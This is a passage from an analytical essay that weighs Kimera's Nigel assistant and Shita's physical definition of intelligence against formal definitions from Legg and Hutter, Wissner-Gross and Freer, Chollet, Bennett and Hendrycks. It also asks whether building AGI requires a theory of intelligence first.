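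Shita told the BBC that "there is no one Nigel" and that each user's copy would adapt to that user. The system would therefore also need a way to tell rules worth passing on to everyone, such as manners in a cinema, from personal ones, such as a rule about one family's babysitter. Kimera also promised that each user's data would stay in an encrypted "personal cloud" that even the company could not access. Kimera could have shared the learned rules without sharing the data, but it did not say whether Nigel worked that way.

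### Etzioni's questions

At the launch in 2016, GeekWire asked Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, about Kimera's AGI claim. He replied by email, asking "What can 'Nigel' actually do?" and "How do we evaluate it?"

Kimera does not seem to have answered him directly, though it partly answered the first question with its cinema announcement a month later and its list of milestones in 2017. The BBC described Nigel's achievements as limited so far and named only one, muting phones in cinemas.

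The second question was still open in 2018. Kimera said that leading technology companies and AI research groups had taken part in the beta, but it did not name them or release any findings from them. RIT was not due to receive the technology until autumn 2018. No outside test of Nigel is known, although anyone with an Android phone could join the beta from June 2017.

A useful evaluation would have been inexpensive. Kimera could have given Nigel to 100 people and a simple counting program to another 100, let both programs change phone settings for a month, and recorded how often the owners reversed the changes. An outsider could have chosen the places to visit, including several that neither program had data on. If Nigel's users had reversed far fewer changes than the other group in the unfamiliar places, the result would have been evidence of transfer, even if Kimera had kept the algorithm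 secret.

### Does the design follow from the theory?

One part of the design fits the theory well. The node is supposed to make a user's goal more likely by changing something in the world, which is close to the best version of Shita's definition of intelligence. But an engineer who defined intelligence as skill at prediction, or as success in earning rewards, could have given the node the same job.

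The rest has little to do with the definition. The three layers deal with where data is stored, who runs the servers and how apps reach customers, problems that any company building a phone assistant faces. Learning by observation is, if anything, a strange choice, because if intelligence consists in changing the world, the natural way for a machine to learn is to make changes and see what happens. A robot arm that learned by trial and error to move cups across a table would have matched Shita's theory more closely than Nigel did.

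## How the definition compares with those AI researchers use

Like Shita, many AI researchers start with the ability to achieve goals. In Legg and Hutter's informal definition, intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which is very close to Shita's Premise 1. Shita then asked what happens physically when someone achieves a goal, while Legg and Hutter asked how to turn an agent's successes and failures into a single number.

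### Universal intelligence

In their framework, an agent acts repeatedly, and each time the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If two heads keep coming up, an intelligent player will suspect that the coins are biased and switch to guessing two. Shita's cup fits this framework too, with a reward when the cup reaches the other side of the table.

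An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of the rewards it can expect:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter limit this total to 1. The sum includes every environment that stays within this limit and that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

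There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next number is 58, which would be marked wrong on an IQ test.

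This example, with invented numbers, compares a chess program with a simple program that learns which button pays.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same button always pays | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Switching buttons every turn pays | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Winning at chess pays | 10 bits | 0.00098 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

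The chess program scores 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.03125 × 0.2 + 0.00098 × 1.0 = 0.032. The simple learner scores 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.4 + 0 = 0.125, almost four times as much. A plain average of the rewards would have put the chess program slightly ahead, at 0.47 against 0.43. The simple learner's lead under the weighted score would be wider in reality, since chess can't be described in 10 bits. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

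The formula therefore has the breadth that Shita's conclusion lacks, and it separates AGI from narrow AI by degree. It also accounts for luck, because V is an *expected* reward. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which a questioner repeatedly points to a $10 note, asks "Yes or No?", and hands over the note if the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in that round. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but yes was still the intelligent answer.

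Landslides and thermostats are also no longer difficult cases. One can treat either as an agent that ignores most of what it observes. It will get a low score, so there is no need for a rule to exclude it.

Nobody can calculate the measure, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by generating random environments and testing an agent in each. But Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a practical test this way "is not straightforward".

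The score also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Suppose a language has a one-bit instruction for chess, and every other program becomes one bit longer to make room for it. Chess now has a weight of 0.5, and the other two environments have 0.0625 and 0.0156. The chess program scores 0.52 and the simple learner 0.06, so their ranking is reversed although neither program has changed. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of language. Bennett points out that a suitable choice can make *any* program optimal. Legg and Hutter proposed using only very simple languages and expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but they conceded that they had no elegant solution.

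Others object to using Occam's razor at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the aim of relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects simplicity as the basis for weighting those environments. The simplest assumption can easily be wrong, as when a doctor who has follow-up records only for patients who came back assumes that the others did equally well.

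The most important limitation for a comparison with Shita is that the reward comes from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter admit that reward is "an interpretation of the state of the environment" and that the universe has no notion of it. The white paper has the same gap, since somebody has to interpret the cup's new position as success. Legg and Hutter fill it by having whoever specifies the environment also specify what earns a reward. This allows the measurement to proceed but doesn't explain where goals come from. They considered letting the agent control its own rewards, but rejected the idea because a perfect agent would simply give itself the maximum, much as a person might take drugs.

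Physics plays only a small part in their definition. They assume that a computer could simulate the agent's environment, and defend this by noting that no known physical law rules it out. They also don't count how much computation the agent uses. The agent with the highest possible score, a mathematical ideal called AIXI, could not run on any computer.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, addressed that last omission by placing the agent inside its environment. The environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits its time and space. "Space" here mainly means room for computation, such as memory, so the resemblance to Shita's vocabulary is partly a coincidence. Still, they published a formal measure of intelligence as a process within the world six years before Kimera's white paper.

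### Keeping options open

Shita's closest rival among physical theories appeared in 2013. The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross, who worked at Harvard and MIT, and the mathematician Cameron Freer, from the University of Hawaii, proposed that intelligent behaviour comes from "causal entropic forces", which push a system towards states from which many different futures are possible. As Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) reported, Wissner-Gross wanted to describe intelligence as "a fundamentally thermodynamic process". Unlike Kimera, the two researchers published an equation:

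F(X₀) = T ∇S(X, τ), evaluated at X = X₀

X₀ is the system's present state. S(X, τ) is the entropy of the paths the system could take from state X over the next τ seconds, roughly a measure of how many different futures are open to it. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which this entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the push.

A rod balanced on a cart has more possible futures while it is upright, because it can still fall later, whereas a fallen rod cannot easily get up again. If 1,000 equally likely futures are open while the rod is upright and only 50 once it has fallen, the entropy, which is the natural logarithm of the number of futures, is about 6.9 for the upright rod and 3.9 for the fallen one. The force therefore moves the cart to keep the rod up.

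Wissner-Gross and Freer tested the idea in simulations with software called Entropica. It balanced the rod in one test and used one object as a tool to get another out of a bin in a second test. According to Inside Science, nobody had given it a specific goal in either test. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at the University of Wyoming, called the results impressive and wanted to understand the mechanism better. He had some reservations, but thought they might come from differences in jargon between fields.

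This is a clear advance on Shita's as a physical definition. It has a quantity one can calculate, at least in small simulations, and it excludes the landslide, because a boulder has more possible futures at the top of a slope than at the bottom.

A theory based only on flexibility can't explain why anyone ever commits to anything, because people keep their options open in order to use them eventually. If a cup has as many possible futures on the left of the table as on the right, there is no entropic reason to move it, even for someone who badly wants it on the right. There is even an entropic reason not to drink the tea, since drinking it ends every future in which the tea is still in the cup. Flexibility is useful for many goals, which is probably why the simulated behaviour looked sensible.

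Goals may also have come in through the set-up, because someone has to choose τ and decide which futures count as different. If every arrangement of the air molecules around the cart counted as a different future, the number of futures would be astronomical whether the rod stood or fell, and the rod would make almost no difference. The result depends on describing the system by the position of the cart and the angle of the rod, which are what the experimenters cared about.

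Real rods fall over unless somebody balances them, so the force is not a physical law that governs carts either. Entropica had to predict the possible futures and then apply the force. In a world more complicated than a cart and a rod, making those predictions would take most of the effort.

### Learning, adapting and matching people

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued against measuring skill itself, because a system can become skilled through enough data or built-in knowledge. If two programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing chess equally well, but one needed a million practice games and the other a hundred, the second is more intelligent by his definition.

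Bennett regards this definition as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's, with the same flaw. Both treat intelligence as a property of software, even though the same software behaves differently on different hardware. Bennett calls this view "computational dualism", after Descartes' division of mind from body. For example, Nigel's code could not detect a cinema on a phone without a location sensor, so the code has no level of performance independent of the phone it runs on.

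Bennett proposes assessing the whole system instead. A body, an environment and a goal together make up a task, and system A is more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can, plus others. This comparison alone doesn't rank a chess program against a phone-muting program, because each can do something the other can't.

Shita would probably find Bennett's definition the most agreeable of those AI researchers have proposed, because it includes the physical system and its surroundings. It also treats a system's purpose as what the system does, which avoids the question of who assigns the goals. A landslide would then count as having some intelligence, with the purpose of moving rocks downhill. But it would complete very few tasks, so Bennett, like Legg and Hutter, can rely on breadth to rank its intelligence very low.

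Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took a more practical approach in *A Definition of AGI*, published in 2025. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they borrow a psychological model of human abilities and divide it into ten equally weighted areas, including reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and memory. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored a little under 60%, and did worst at storing new long-term memories. The method gives a clear number, but it measures intelligence against human abilities, which Shita wanted to avoid, and would give an octopus a very low score.

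Each of these definitions suggests a different experiment on Nigel.

| Definition | What it measures | A test for Nigel |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Expected reward across environments, with simple ones weighted more | Give Nigel a reward signal and hundreds of computer-generated games |
| Causal entropic forces | How well a system keeps future options open | Count the options left to a user after Nigel acts and after it does nothing |
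| Skill acquisition | New skill gained per unit of experience, allowing for built-in knowledge | Disclose what Kimera built in, then count the visits Nigel needs to learn each new kind of place |
| Adaptation | The range of tasks the whole system can complete | Compare Nigel's tasks with a human scientist's, including planning and running experiments |
| Human abilities | Performance in ten areas of human cognition | Give Nigel the same questions as a well-educated adult |

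Universal intelligence would be a particularly hard test for Nigel. The basic learner that Legg and Hutter describe keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Promoters described Nigel's "subnets" as records of what people did, which makes them similar to that table without the rewards. In a computer-generated game with nobody to copy, Nigel would have nothing to learn from unless Kimera added a way for it to learn from the results of its own actions.

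Chollet's definition favours Kimera most, since learning to mute phones after three days is a claim about efficiency. Under that definition, though, the undisclosed guidance to testers matters a great deal, as does any map that already labelled buildings as cinemas. If two programs learned the rule from the same 50 visits, but one started with the map and the other had to work out what a cinema is, they would deserve very different scores.

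### Does AGI need a theory first?

Shita could be right that AGI requires a scientific theory of intelligence even if his own definition of intelligence is wrong. NickGilman reports the belief that understanding the nature of intelligence is the best path to AGI. PodLM's machine-generated script attributes to Shita the claim that deep learning is an engineering feat with no explanatory principle behind it.

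Several researchers with no connection to Kimera hold related views. In 2011, Legg and Veness argued that without a more precise definition of intelligence, researchers could not reliably measure progress towards generally intelligent machines. This is a modest claim, because people can build something they can't measure well.

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, makes the much stronger claim that progress towards AGI is limited by theory, and that more data and larger models will not be enough. Thomas defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge, and an AGI as a system that can do this without limit. He gives two main reasons for thinking that current methods fall short. First, observation alone cannot generally show what would happen under an intervention, as in the example of the calorie-counting app. Second, a language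 model's design fixes the set of hypotheses it can represent, so training can only choose among them. Thomas compares such a model to a pocket calculator, which contains knowledge but never adds to it.

The argument about observation is correct, but it applies at least as much to Nigel, which learned by watching people, as to language models. Developers now also train models by trial and error, and a model that writes a program, runs it and reads the error message is intervening in a limited environment and learning what happens.

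The argument about fixed hypotheses is weaker. A language model can produce any text that fits within its length limit, including a correct theory that nobody has thought of yet, so its design doesn't rule out new explanations as a calculator's does. The important question is whether the model can find a good explanation among an enormous number of bad ones, and we have to test models to answer it.

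Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, compare the state of AI to that of electricity between Volta's first battery in 1800 and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism in the 1860s. They accept that current AI works, but think that engineering without a theory is probably unsustainable and that reliable, understandable AI will need one. Their analogy fits both sides of the debate, because engineers had electric motors and a telegraph network before Maxwell's theory, but radio depended on it. A theory of intelligence might likewise be unnecessary for building general machines but very useful for predicting when they will fail.

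Evolution is a difficult case for anyone who thinks the theory has to come first. It produced human intelligence, the one example of general intelligence that everyone accepts, through what Poggio and Gabrieli call "a long and blind optimization process", without anyone understanding intelligence. Shita could plausibly answer that evolution took hundreds of millions of years and that engineers with a theory would be faster, but that would make a theory useful rather than necessary.

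Recent AI is further evidence against the requirement, because none of its developers started from a physical definition of a goal. By January 2026, as Poggio and Gabrieli describe, AI systems were writing code, analysing genomes, composing music and translating languages, and nobody could fully explain why they worked so well. By that autumn, the heads of large technology companies were calling a language model an AGI. Whether or not that label is right, this breadth came from deep learning, which Shita had doubted would lead to AGI. Developers also got something like the single general method that Kimera had promised, since much the same training procedure produces a model that can translate a letter and debug a program.

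Bennett's middle position seems closer to the truth than Thomas's. He grants that adding more computing power and data will eventually work, but objects that it wastes both. If he is right, a theory would mainly help by making general systems cheaper and quicker to train.

To do so, it would have to rule out some designs in favour of others. One principle Poggio and Gabrieli propose, "sparse compositionality", is an attempt at this. It holds that the functions worth learning are built from small parts, each with only a few inputs. For a function of 100 inputs that can each take ten values, a complete table of outputs would have 10^100 entries, far more than anyone could learn. If the function is instead a tree of 99 small functions, each combining two ten-valued inputs into a ten-valued output, 99 tables of 100 entries are enough, a total of 9,900 entries. This gives an engineer a reason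 to build networks with many layers. Shita's premise that every goal requires moving particles is equally true of a network with one layer and a network with a hundred, so it gives no reason to prefer either.
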